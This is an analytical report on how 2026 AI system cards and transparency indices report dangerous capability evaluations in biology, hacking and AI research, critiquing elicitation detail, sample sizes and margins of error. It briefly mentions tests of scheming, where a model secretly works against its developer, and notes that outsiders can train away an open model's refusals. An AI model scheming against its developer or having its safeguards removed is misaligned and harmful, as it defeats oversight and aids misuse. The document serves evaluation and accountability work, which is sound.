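All the entries above count something as disclosed if the developer mentions it. Two tests in the GPT-5.5 card show that readers need more than a mention to judge a result.

#### A biology test

In the protein binding test, the model has to pick out the one protein among five that binds to a target. OpenAI says it gave the model predicted 3D structures, a computer and a browser "to fully elicit its tool-use and reasoning capabilities", and reports pass@4. It also says it chose five proteins that are at least 85% similar in sequence and that AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, had rated as likely binders. This is a detailed account by the standards of these documents. It might earn half a point under STREAM's elicitation criterion.

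GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 3.46%, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored zero. If each of the 492 binding sites was one problem, the first two scores correspond to 17 and 2 correct answers. Newer models with more computation are unlikely to know less about proteins, so they may have scored lower because they had become more inclined to name several candidates, or because they relied on the AlphaFold ratings that OpenAI had deliberately made useless.

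To choose between these explanations, a reader would need the instructions given to the model, the software on the computer, the token limit and an example of a failed attempt. OpenAI names the tools but gives none of these details.

#### A hacking test

VulnLMP is OpenAI's most open-ended hacking test. The model searches for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and tries to turn them into working attacks. The scaffold lets the model pursue many lines of investigation in parallel, and some runs lasted several days. A separate system checks whether an attack worked.

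GPT-5.5 found credible flaws but produced no complete attack, and OpenAI cites this as evidence that the model was below its Critical threshold. That evidence is stronger the harder OpenAI tried to get an attack, so a failure after $1 million of computing would mean much more than one after $1,000. OpenAI says only that it used "high test-time-compute configurations" and does not report the number of tokens, the cost, or the number of runs or software projects.

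OpenAI also says that the model worked within campaigns that were "supervised and redirected over time", but doesn't say whether people or software redirected them. The Critical threshold requires a model to succeed alone. If people helped and the model still failed, the result is stronger evidence that it could not have done so. These details would have been useful in April, because OpenAI first rated a model Critical in hacking less than five months later.

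OpenAI's description of CVE-Bench is no longer than its account of VulnLMP, but it is less vague and comes much closer to letting someone else repeat the test. It gives the benchmark's version number, the prompt configuration and the number of attempts (three), and says that the model had no access to the applications' source code. It also says that technical problems limited OpenAI to 34 of the 40 challenges. An outsider would still need to know which 34 OpenAI ran and what token limit it set.

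OpenAI's card shows, in its account of AISI's results, how briefly elicitation can be reported. One sentence gives the two token limits and notes that performance was still improving when the models reached them. Readers can learn from it how much effort went into the test, that the score is probably too low, and what token limits to use in a repeat.

### Changes since 2025

A comparison with the winter 2025 edition of the same index shows that Meta's reporting changed the most. For Llama 4, Meta said it had run tests designed by experts on chemical and biological weapons, but did not describe their scope or methods. Its report on Muse Spark describes scaffolds, attempts, model variants and limitations across several areas.

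Google kept METR's scaffold for its AI research tests and omitted the same number of tasks. Its hacking tests expanded from eight challenges to 50 on one benchmark, plus a second, harder benchmark. xAI seems to have disclosed less than before. For Grok 4, the Institute recorded the software xAI used to run its hacking tests, a harness, and a statement about the tested version, but it lists none of these for Grok 4.1. OpenAI's reporting changed less. The company noted that it had set GPT-5 to its maximum trained verbosity in some tests, but the dangerous capability section for GPT-5.5 doesn't mention this setting.

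Later cards from Anthropic show why developers should report token budgets and do so carefully. On June 3, 2026, six days after releasing its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". Readers who had assumed the model was working with a modest budget would have misjudged the result.

The July card for Claude Opus 5 went further by giving results at two time limits. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that the model performed close to Mythos 5 on two tests of exploiting software flaws when both had two hours, but fell behind when they had six. Readers who saw only the two-hour scores would have thought the models about equally dangerous. The six-hour scores showed that Mythos 5 makes better use of extra time, which matters if attackers can wait.

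The same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card covered three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. A card that covers several models needs to state which model each score is for. Both companies have published newer cards since, so their practices may have changed again.

### Developers with nothing to compare

The Future of Life Institute found no public account of elicitation for DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai did report that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software. It presented the score as an ordinary measure of ability rather than as part of a risk assessment, but the score still shows that GLM-5 has some relevant skill.

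The four companies may have run dangerous capability tests despite the lack of public information. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, and of the four, only Z.ai answered its survey. Chinese developers also have to submit safety assessments to regulators that outsiders may never see. Those assessments may not include such tests, however, because the Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks such as help with biological weapons.

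Readers also can't infer that a model is safe or dangerous from the details a card omits. When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can fill in some of the missing information by running their own tests. They can choose any prompts, scaffold and budget, and can train away the model's refusals first. But they usually get the weights only on release, when the developer can no longer take them back.

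## What 2026 cards say about baselines, sample sizes and uncertainty

A score means little unless the reader knows how many questions the test had, how people did on the same questions, and what score would have worried the developer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives at least one of these facts for most of its tests, but its text and tables give no confidence interval for any dangerous capability test that OpenAI ran itself. For some conclusions, developers no longer rely on a numerical threshold and instead compare models with one another or ask their staff.

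### Fifteen tests in one card

OpenAI describes 15 dangerous capability tests that it ran on GPT-5.5. This table shows what the card's text and tables state about each.

| Test | Pages | Items | Attempts | People behind the comparison | Score set as a warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 22–23 | 350 | Not stated | Experts, number not stated | None |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 23 | 108 | Not stated | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of lab work | None |
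| Tacit knowledge | 24 | Not stated | Not stated | Experts, number not stated | None |
| TroubleshootingBench | 24–25 | 156, from 52 protocols | Not stated | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% |
| Biochemistry knowledge | 25 | Not stated | 4 | None | A rise of 30 points |
| Protein binding | 25–26 | 492 sites on 43 proteins | 4 | None | 50% |
| DNA design | 26 | 550 | 1 | None | 80% |
| Hacking challenges | 28–29 | Not stated | 16 | None | None |
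| CVE-Bench | 30 | 34 | 3 | None | None |
| Simulated networks | 30–31 | 15 | 16 | None | None |
| VulnLMP | 31–32 | Not stated | Not stated | None | A working exploit, by implication |
| Monorepo-Bench (code changes) | 34–35 | Not stated | Not stated | None | None |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 35 | 30 | Not stated | Contest entrants, through medal cut-offs | None |
| Research debugging | 36–37 | 41 | Not stated | Researchers who first fixed the bugs | None |
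| OpenAI-Proof Q&A (research bottlenecks) | 37 | 20 | 1 | Teams that first solved the problems | None |

OpenAI gives the number of items for ten of the tests. It names a numerical warning line for only four, all in biology.

OpenAI decided in advance that a rise of 30 percentage points in biochemistry between models would call for further investigation. Of the two GPT-5.5 versions, Pro had the larger rise, at 8.29 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking. Setting a threshold beforehand is good practice, but this threshold is less useful if OpenAI always compares a model with the one before it, because smaller gains could add up without triggering an investigation. Two successive rises of 29 points, for example, would take the score from 31% to 89%.

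Some of the missing intervals would not change the conclusion. The DNA design test has 550 prompts, 50 for each of 11 target proteins, so the effective sample may be much smaller than 550. But GPT-5.5 won only 13.82% of its comparisons, and no reasonable adjustment for the grouping of prompts by protein would close the gap to the 80% threshold.

The tacit knowledge result is harder to interpret because GPT-5.5 Pro scored so close to the expert consensus and OpenAI doesn't say how many questions there were. The smallest set of right-or-wrong answers that gives Pro's score of 81.67% is 49 correct out of 60. If the test has 60 questions, Pro beat the experts by one question, and the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. A larger test, or an average over several runs, could give the same percentage.

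### Human performance as a yardstick

The people behind the biology baselines are described reasonably well for two tests and barely at all for two others. For virology troubleshooting, OpenAI gives the median expert's score, 22.1%, but not the number of experts or their testing conditions. Every model in the comparison beat that score. Beating it was striking when models first did so, but it is little help in judging whether GPT-5.5 is more dangerous than its predecessor, since both models did.

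OpenAI describes no cyber or AI research test that people took under the same conditions as the model. The closest is MLE-Bench, in which the model has to earn at least a bronze medal in past contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build machine learning models. Human entrants set the standard for those medals, but they chose to compete and may have had weeks to work on a problem. OpenAI's High threshold in AI research is instead based on comparison with a good mid-career research engineer at OpenAI.

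In the two tests that OpenAI built from its own research history, the human score is 100% by construction, because OpenAI could include only problems that somebody had eventually solved. GPT-5.5's median of 50.5% on the debugging test looks poor by comparison, and the best score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, 5.8%, looks far worse. Yet the 41 bugs in the debugging test took experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and each of the 20 bottlenecks in OpenAI-Proof Q&A delayed a major project by at least a day and took a team more than a day to solve.

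Neither figure shows what a single mid-career engineer would score. An engineer working alone might well fail to solve a problem that had stumped a team for a day. If such engineers also solved only one or two of the 20 bottlenecks, a score of 5.8% would be no evidence that a model performs worse than they do. OpenAI could measure this by giving a few of the problems to engineers who hadn't seen them. That would take some staff time, but OpenAI already paid for expert baselines in biology, where its models had crossed the High threshold long before.

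The small number of bottlenecks also makes the score hard to interpret. The 5.8% score is from GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model that did better than GPT-5.5. With 20 problems and one right-or-wrong attempt at each, every possible score would be a multiple of five percentage points, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit, but it doesn't say which. One success in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the newer model was actually worse.

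OpenAI also leaves unclear how it gets from the test scores to the rating. Page 21 of the card says that GPT-5.5 has no plausible chance of reaching High in AI research, but the introduction to the tests on page 34 says that the results rule out High for GPT-5.4 Thinking. That sentence was probably left over from the previous card. The error is small, but this is the only place where OpenAI connects these scores to the threshold, and it doesn't specify a score on any of the tests that would have changed the rating.

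### Margins of error

The only dangerous capability scores with a margin of error in the text of the GPT-5.5 card come from the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI reproduces the margins without saying what they measure or how many tasks the institute used, but both can be worked out from the figures. The institute's four scores on expert-level tasks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are 90.5%, 71.4%, 66.7% and 52.4%, which correspond to 19, 15, 14 and 11 out of 21. For 21 tasks, the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, with a small-sample correction, gives margins of 12.9 and 19.8 points on the two pass@5 scores, which match the card.

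These margins are therefore almost certainly 95% intervals for how the score might change with a different set of similar tasks. This kind of margin is wider and more useful than the kind SecureBio reports on virology. The institute's margins on pass@1 are somewhat narrower than the formula for right-or-wrong results would give, as expected if a model solves some tasks on only some attempts. Readers shouldn't have to work this out themselves when a label such as "21 tasks, 95% interval across tasks" would have been enough.

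A small sample can show that a model is able to do something, even if it is too small to show how often. In the same institute's simulated corporate network, GPT-5.5 completed the whole 32-step attack, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The best result by any model was three in ten. The intervals around these rates, about 2% to 40% and 11% to 60%, overlap too much to tell which model is more reliable. But one success is enough to establish that GPT-5.5 can complete the attack, which earlier OpenAI models had not done.

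OpenAI reports a pass or fail for each of the 15 scenarios in its own network test, so readers can calculate how easily chance could produce a difference between models. They could not do this from the overall percentages alone. GPT-5.5 passed three scenarios that GPT-5.4 Thinking had failed and failed none that it had passed, which raised the score from 73% to 93%. If the two models were equally good and each change was equally likely to go either way, all three changes would go in the same direction about one time in four. The increase is therefore only suggestive evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at this test. The table does not show how often each model succeeded in a scenario, because one success in 16 trials counts as a pass just as 16 do.

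Irregular reported that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4. The average success rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for GPT-5.4, which suggests a much bigger improvement than the number of scenarios solved. Without the number of attempts at each scenario, readers cannot calculate a margin of error for either rate.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the results of its fixed jailbreak tests and describes one drop in an image safety test as not statistically significant. These tests measure safeguards, but OpenAI could just as easily report intervals for biology scores.

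### Sample sizes at other developers

Cyber results are the easiest to compare across cards because several developers use the same public benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reportedly ran 35 of the Cybench challenges and 1,507 CyberGym tasks. A score of 96% on 35 challenges is compatible with a true rate between about 84% and 99%, so Cybench can no longer distinguish between strong models. CyberGym is more than 40 times as large, so its margin of error is at most 2.5 points.

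Meta ran Muse Spark 30 times on each Cybench challenge, which gives a better estimate of how often it solves those challenges, but not of how it would do on others. Google used 50 challenges on one hacking benchmark, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points at a score of 50%. It also used a second, harder set. Its AI research result is based on five tasks. Each takes hours of work and yields a graded score, so the five provide more information than five multiple-choice questions would, but one unusual task still makes up a fifth of the average.

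An advantage of Google's framework is that its alert thresholds let readers see that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking result had a consequence, even though the model stayed below the capability threshold. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found no data from xAI on AI research capabilities, so there is no sample to assess for Grok 4.1.

The 11 experts who reportedly red-teamed Opus 4.7 in biology are also a sample, though cards seldom treat them as one. Experts can find a dangerous answer that benchmarks would miss. If they find none, readers need to know each expert's field and how long they spent testing, because a week of testing by each of 11 virologists would be more reassuring than an afternoon by each of 11 biologists.

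### Human uplift studies

The Future of Life Institute grades developers on human uplift trials separately from their other capability tests. Among the developers compared here, Anthropic has the clearest series of these trials, and the tables of contents in its system cards show how the subject of the trials changed.

| Anthropic card | Date | Human uplift trials | Starting page |
|---|---|---|---|
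| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Acquiring a biological weapon | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Virology | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Creative biology; virology protocols | 175; 176 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Virology protocols; a catastrophic biology scenario | 27; 29 |

Anthropic's Opus 4 card reported an acquisition trial. Its Opus 4.5 card instead reported a virology trial, tied to the company's next safety level, and by February Anthropic was running two trials for Opus 4.6. Once a company has accepted that its model can help a novice and has put safeguards in place, another trial with novices and a known weapon would not resolve any remaining question, so the trials move on to harder tasks.

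Two April 2026 cards for flagship models include no such trial. Anthropic says the weapons chapter of its Opus 4.7 card covers expert red-teaming and automated tests. Omitting a trial from that card is defensible because Anthropic had already published two with the stronger Mythos Preview that month.

The GPT-5.5 card includes no such trial. OpenAI already treated the model as High in biology, so a trial with novices could not have raised the rating, though a trial with experts could have, because the Critical threshold includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The card's closest equivalent is the US government's testing of whether the model could assist biology experts, which OpenAI reports without scores.

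The word "uplift" can appear in a card without a study of people using the model. OpenAI reports Irregular's finding that GPT-5.5 gives "significant uplift" to a novice or moderately skilled hacker, but all the Irregular results it reports are for the model working alone. The finding may well be right, since a model that can break into a system unaided would be useful to somebody who can't. But it is inferred from tests with no human participants, which didn't measure how much better a novice would do with the model's help.

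In the tests reported in Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2, teams used the model, and graders and participants estimated how the work would have gone without it. People may be poor judges of that, and the sample was small. Of 16 respondents, 13 said they would have run out of time, which gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 93%. A control group working without the model would have allowed the difference to be measured directly.

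A trial with a control group can still be too small to show whether a model helps. Suppose 10 of 16 people with a model complete a task and 5 of 16 without it do. The success rate has doubled, but the difference of 31 points has a margin of error of about 33, so the trial can't rule out that the model made no difference. A developer that finds "no significant uplift" in a small trial may therefore have learned very little. The card should give the size of each group, the participants' backgrounds, the time allowed and the spread of scores, so that readers can judge whether a result is reassuring or just uninformative.

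Most trials in the table had participants write a plan or protocol, or tested knowledge that would go into one. In a wet-lab trial, such as the one at Panoplia Laboratories, participants do the practical work, which can fail because of contamination or clumsy technique even when the protocol is good. Wet-lab trials are slower and more expensive than written ones, but they are more relevant to a threshold about making a weapon. A card that relies on written protocols should explain why the results would carry over to lab work.

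In OpenAI's newer tests, the model does the work in place of a human. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the outside firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could complete on its own, using three harmless stand-in organisms. The test corresponds to the other half of the Critical threshold in biology, which concerns a model that can do the laboratory work itself. It doesn't measure how much the model helps an expert.

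In another new test, Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI obtained 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers. However, the sample is small, and results from the same laboratory may resemble each other. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which is appropriate given these limits.

### When judgement replaces a score

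Tests become less informative as models approach the maximum score. OpenAI used to report results on hacking challenges at high school, college and professional level, and now reports only the professional ones. GPT-5.5 did so well on those that OpenAI did not run them on GPT-5.5 Pro. A score near the maximum can still show that a model has a skill, but not how much further the skill goes, so the developer needs another way to decide whether the model has crossed a higher threshold.

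Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 4.7's abilities lie between those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It concluded that the model therefore did not advance the company's frontier or change the latest Risk Report's analysis of the risk from automated AI research. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz similarly summarises the release decision as a finding that the model was not substantially different from Opus 4.6 on any key risk.

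The reasoning is valid, and a reader can tell that the conclusion would have changed if Opus 4.7 had done better than Mythos Preview at research. But the conclusion depends on Anthropic's judgement about Mythos Preview, which was the least certain judgement the company had made on the subject.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it compresses two years of AI progress into one. No test measures that directly, so for Mythos Preview the company used task scores (from page 35), a staff survey (page 37), examples of the model's mistakes (pages 37 to 41) and a trend in general ability (from page 41). It found that the model's gains were above the previous trend, as one would expect if AI had begun to speed up research. It attributed those gains to other causes and concluded that the model was below the threshold, "with less confidence than for any prior model".

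Anthropic deserves credit for that last admission, but the whole conclusion depends on the attribution. A trend can show that progress has sped up but not why, and Anthropic's own staff are best placed to know why. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark to check a score, but to check this judgement they need Anthropic to publish what went into it.

Later cards again rely on comparisons between models. Anthropic concluded in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and in July it said Opus 5 was not more capable "overall" than Fable 5. A model can be weaker on average but stronger in one dangerous area, so these comparisons are convincing only when made separately for each area.

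Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had still not added hacking to the risks its framework covers when it released Opus 4.7, even though it had held back Mythos Preview largely because of hacking. The framework therefore had no formal cyber threshold to compare results against, and no cyber score could have changed a conclusion under it, however many tasks the test had.

OpenAI's most serious rating also began with a judgement. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in the coming Astra model, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. By the release in September, it had concluded that the model met the threshold (the chapter on these ratings begins on page 71 of the card's PDF version). "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, and it led OpenAI to add protections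 early. The GPT-5.5 card used a different standard for AI research, under which the model had to show a plausible chance of reaching High before OpenAI would treat it as a concern. Readers need to know which standard a developer is using, because the same evidence can meet one and not the other.

The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and also wants measurable thresholds from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Quantitative thresholds would help where a good test exists, but without one a number may only look more rigorous, like the 30-point line in biochemistry. It would be more useful to accept that some of these conclusions are judgements and to report them as carefully as test results.

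| Basis for the conclusion | What the card should report |
|---|---|
| A test near its ceiling | The items the model still fails, and the harder test that will replace this one |
| Comparison with a stronger model | Both models' scores on the same items in each subject, and the confidence behind the stronger model's rating |
| A staff survey | The exact question, how many people the developer asked, how many answered, and the spread of answers |
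| A trend in general ability | The data behind the line, the margin on its slope, and how the developer separated AI's contribution from other causes |
| Expert assessment | How many experts took part, what they examined, and where they disagreed |

STREAM's falsification criterion makes sense for all of these too. For a survey, the threshold could simply be a certain share of staff saying the model could replace a colleague.

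OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), makes some progress on this. Its contents list separates the tests used to assess a High or Critical rating from "additional informational assessments", whereas readers of the GPT-5.5 card had to guess which of the seven biology tests mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also lists a section on an OpenAI version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a measure of general ability. Anthropic had used its own version for Mythos Preview.

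The ratings may be more revealing than the new headings. In July, OpenAI placed all three GPT-5.6 models below High in AI research. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The two models were released on the same day, and OpenAI has described the High threshold only in words. On any test given to both, the point at which OpenAI's judgement changed lies between their scores.

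## Expert grades and transparency indices

Few people have time to compare system cards in detail, so several groups publish grades or scores. The results depend heavily on the method, because reviewers can judge the quality of a company's tests, whereas a checklist usually records only whether the company published something. DeepSeek, for example, gets an F from expert reviewers for its risk testing but a middling score on a checklist of general transparency.

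### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators for its AI Safety Index of July 2026. Its staff collected evidence from public documents and a 35-question company survey, then summarised it in grading sheets for seven outside reviewers, most of them academics. The indicators fall into six domains, and each reviewer gave a company one letter grade for a whole domain. The Institute set no weights within a domain, so a reviewer who cared most about human uplift trials could base the grade on them. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, using the American scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and then averaged the six domain scores.

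Tests for dangerous capabilities come under Risk Assessment, which has six indicators. Three cover the company's own work: whether it runs such tests, how clearly it explains its elicitation, and whether it runs human uplift trials. The other three cover outside review of its evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 |
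|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ (1.32) | D |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F (0.47) | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F (0.33) | Not graded |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each got a C+ in Risk Assessment. OpenAI was slightly ahead because two reviewers thought it covered the widest range of risks. One praised Anthropic's tests of autonomous research and of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Google gave less detail in its model cards. Meta lost credit for reporting no tests of manipulation, and xAI for having no data on AI research. The four companies with an F gave the reviewers almost nothing to assess.

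A panel can also object to omissions shared by every company, which a checklist of published tests would not show. One reviewer complained that the companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they chose which risks to test.

The overall grade is a poor guide to dangerous capability testing, because Risk Assessment makes up only a sixth of it. xAI ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba in that domain but below both overall. The letters also exaggerate some small differences. The Institute seems to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 became a C because it was 0.02 short of a C+, and xAI's 0.65 became an F because it was 0.05 short of a D-. (Elsewhere in the same report, the Institute gives OpenAI a C+.)

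Differences of this size mean little, since the reviewers may well have disagreed with each other by more. The Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, and not every reviewer graded every domain. If five reviewers graded a domain and one gave a B instead of a C, the average would rise by 0.2, two-thirds of the gap between a C and a C+.

The reviewers also worked from the same summaries, so they were all exposed to any mistake in a grading sheet, such as the one about repeated attempts in OpenAI's AI research tests.

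#### Earlier editions

The Institute published earlier editions in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. Of the 37 indicators in the July 2026 edition, 35 carry over from December, including all six in Risk Assessment. The two new ones, on safety incidents and military use, are in Current Harms. Risk Assessment would therefore be the fairest domain to compare across the last two editions, but the July 2026 scorecard shows the December grades only for the overall result.

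The largest falls were from D to F, at xAI and DeepSeek. The new indicators are unlikely to explain all of xAI's fall. If the Institute also rounded down in December, xAI's overall score dropped by at least 0.35. Because that score is an average of six domains, Current Harms would have had to fall by at least 2.1 points to cause the drop alone, which is roughly the difference between a C and a zero. xAI also did not answer the survey this time, though it had for the previous edition, so the reviewers had less information. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is small enough that one reviewer could have caused it.

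#### AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims

Zach Stein-Perlman's websites, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, inspired parts of the Institute's approach. AI Lab Watch evaluates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, and AI Safety Claims tracks what they say about the safety of their models. According to the Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on September 15, 2025 and AI Safety Claims on September 1, 2025. Neither site therefore covers the 2026 cards. The Institute still uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research in its Existential Safety domain, and adds newer work itself.

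Detailed assessments like these go out of date quickly, and one person would struggle to keep up with how often companies like Anthropic publish system cards. The Institute has a staff and a panel, but by the end of the year its July grades also left out several newer models.

### Points for disclosure

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies more mechanically, giving them one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) presented the first edition and stated the index's aim, which is to encourage developers to share more information.

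*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The team asked each company to submit a report on its own practices. Seven did, and for the other six the team gathered the information itself, using AI agents to search and checking each item by hand. Of the indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern how people use it.

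Only five indicators come under the heading of risks:

| Indicator | What the company has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Risks taxonomy | The risks it considered while developing the model |
| Risks evaluation | Results of risk tests that it ran before release, published at release |
| External reproducibility | Code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat those tests |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | The outside organisations that evaluated the model before release |
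| External risk evaluation | The parties that it contracted to evaluate risks |

A separate indicator on release requires the company to disclose its risk thresholds. None of the six definitions mentions the number of test questions, human baselines or margins of error. The reproducibility indicator is the most demanding, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 would presumably fail it because the card doesn't include the required prompts.

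IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. In principle, a company could match IBM's total without earning any points for risks. Wan and colleagues find that companies tend to publish risk evaluations but disclose too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the evaluations, which fits the evidence from individual cards.

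The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. These changes are partly due to the method. In 2024 the team first asked companies to submit reports, and many included new information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the team changed the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter. But some of the decline reflects less disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

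Another checklist covers what happens after release. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) gave nine companies that sell access to their models a score out of 37. They asked whether each company gives every version a fixed name, records changes, and lets outsiders connect its published safety results to the model customers are using. Seven of the nine publish safety scores, but none offers a way to verify that the model now in use is the one it tested.

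Anthropic came closest, because it names a fixed version in its evaluation documents. Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit, noting that some of its dangerous capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to look for danger, but readers can't attribute every score in the card to the released model.

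### Counting benchmarks and missing settings

Two other projects measure whether results from different companies are comparable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field, checks which public benchmarks developers report for seven leading models. It lists 36 of 63 possible results for nine benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and coding, and five of 63 for nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI. Claude Opus 4.5 accounts for three of those five, and no other model has more than one.

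The second count is weak evidence about dangerous capability testing, because only two of the nine safety benchmarks measure knowledge or skill relevant to weapons or hacking: WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, and Cybench. The others cover subjects such as bias, refusals and factual accuracy. None of the 15 dangerous capability tests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card is on the list, so a developer could report all 15 and get no credit for them. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers run their own evaluations, and says its concern is the lack of a common set that outsiders can compare.

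A common set would have costs too, because developers would have to keep reporting tests like Cybench after the strongest models had outgrown them.

The count may also be incomplete. The table has no entries for Grok 4.1, but the Future of Life Institute found results on both WMDP and Cybench in that model's card. Stanford may have looked at xAI's launch announcement and missed the card, though that is a guess.

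The *Evaluation Cards* project is much larger, with 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks by June 2026. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, it checks whether the record includes the basic settings needed to rerun the test, but it gives no grades and sets no pass mark. These settings are the token limit and the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary between runs. Agent tasks also need details such as the scaffold and the limits on each attempt.

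| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations missing at least one basic setting | 96.5% |
| Missing the token limit | 95.6% |
| Missing the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent results missing the evaluation plan and limits | 100% |
| Basic settings present when the developer reported the result | 0.0% |
| Basic settings present when an outsider reported the result | 16.6% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |

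The two rows on developers and outsiders come from 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported results. They are the most useful figures here because they compare the two groups on the same models and tests. Developers know their settings and could report them with almost no effort.

A field may be blank even though the information was published. The project draws on leaderboards, testing software and contributions from volunteers, and it may have missed settings described in system cards. The median for documentation, three of the 28 fields that the project looks for, is especially hard to interpret because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching record in the collection that supplies most of the descriptive fields. The median benchmark therefore probably has no such record, and the figure reflects the project's coverage as well as the benchmark makers' documentation habits.

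Missing settings matter most when two results disagree. Most pairs of model and benchmark (98.2%) had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups the results differed by more than the project's threshold of 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether a difference came from chance, a different token limit or a mistake.

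This database mainly covers ordinary public benchmarks, so its percentages don't apply to system cards. But most of the 2026 cards also omit the token limit.

### Where the rankings disagree

This table compares the seven companies that appear in every exercise that names companies. The transparency index's middle group averages 36 points out of 100, and its bottom group averages 15.

| Company | AI Safety Index, Risk Assessment | Transparency index, 2025 | *Silent Updates*, out of 37 | Safety benchmarks in the AI Index, out of 9 |
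|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Middle | 20 | 3 |
| OpenAI | C+ | Middle | 23 | 1 |
| Google | C+ | Middle | 18 | 0 |
| Meta | D+ | Middle | 8 | 0 |
| xAI | D- | Bottom | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | Middle | 15 | 0 |
| Mistral | F | Bottom | 15 | 1 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank above Meta, xAI and Mistral in the first three columns. The transparency index puts Meta in the same group as the three leaders, but Meta scored lower than each of them. The agreement across columns is somewhat informative, although the exercises are not independent. They rely on many of the same documents, and Abraham and Bucknall took some of their questions from the transparency index. The AI Index also reprints the transparency index's average scores, so the decline shown in both is a single finding.

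Most of the disagreements come from what each exercise counts. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and technical papers on how it built them. Both can earn points on Stanford's index, where only five of the 100 indicators concern risks, but the Institute gives no credit for either in its Risk Assessment domain. IBM, which scored highest on Stanford's index, isn't in the AI Safety Index because the Institute chooses mainly companies with the most capable models.

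Whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher also depends on the questions asked. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic satisfied almost every indicator that OpenAI did, plus some that OpenAI did not. OpenAI leads by three points on Abraham and Bucknall's questions, which focus on versions and changes after release. Neither result shows which company describes its biology tests better.

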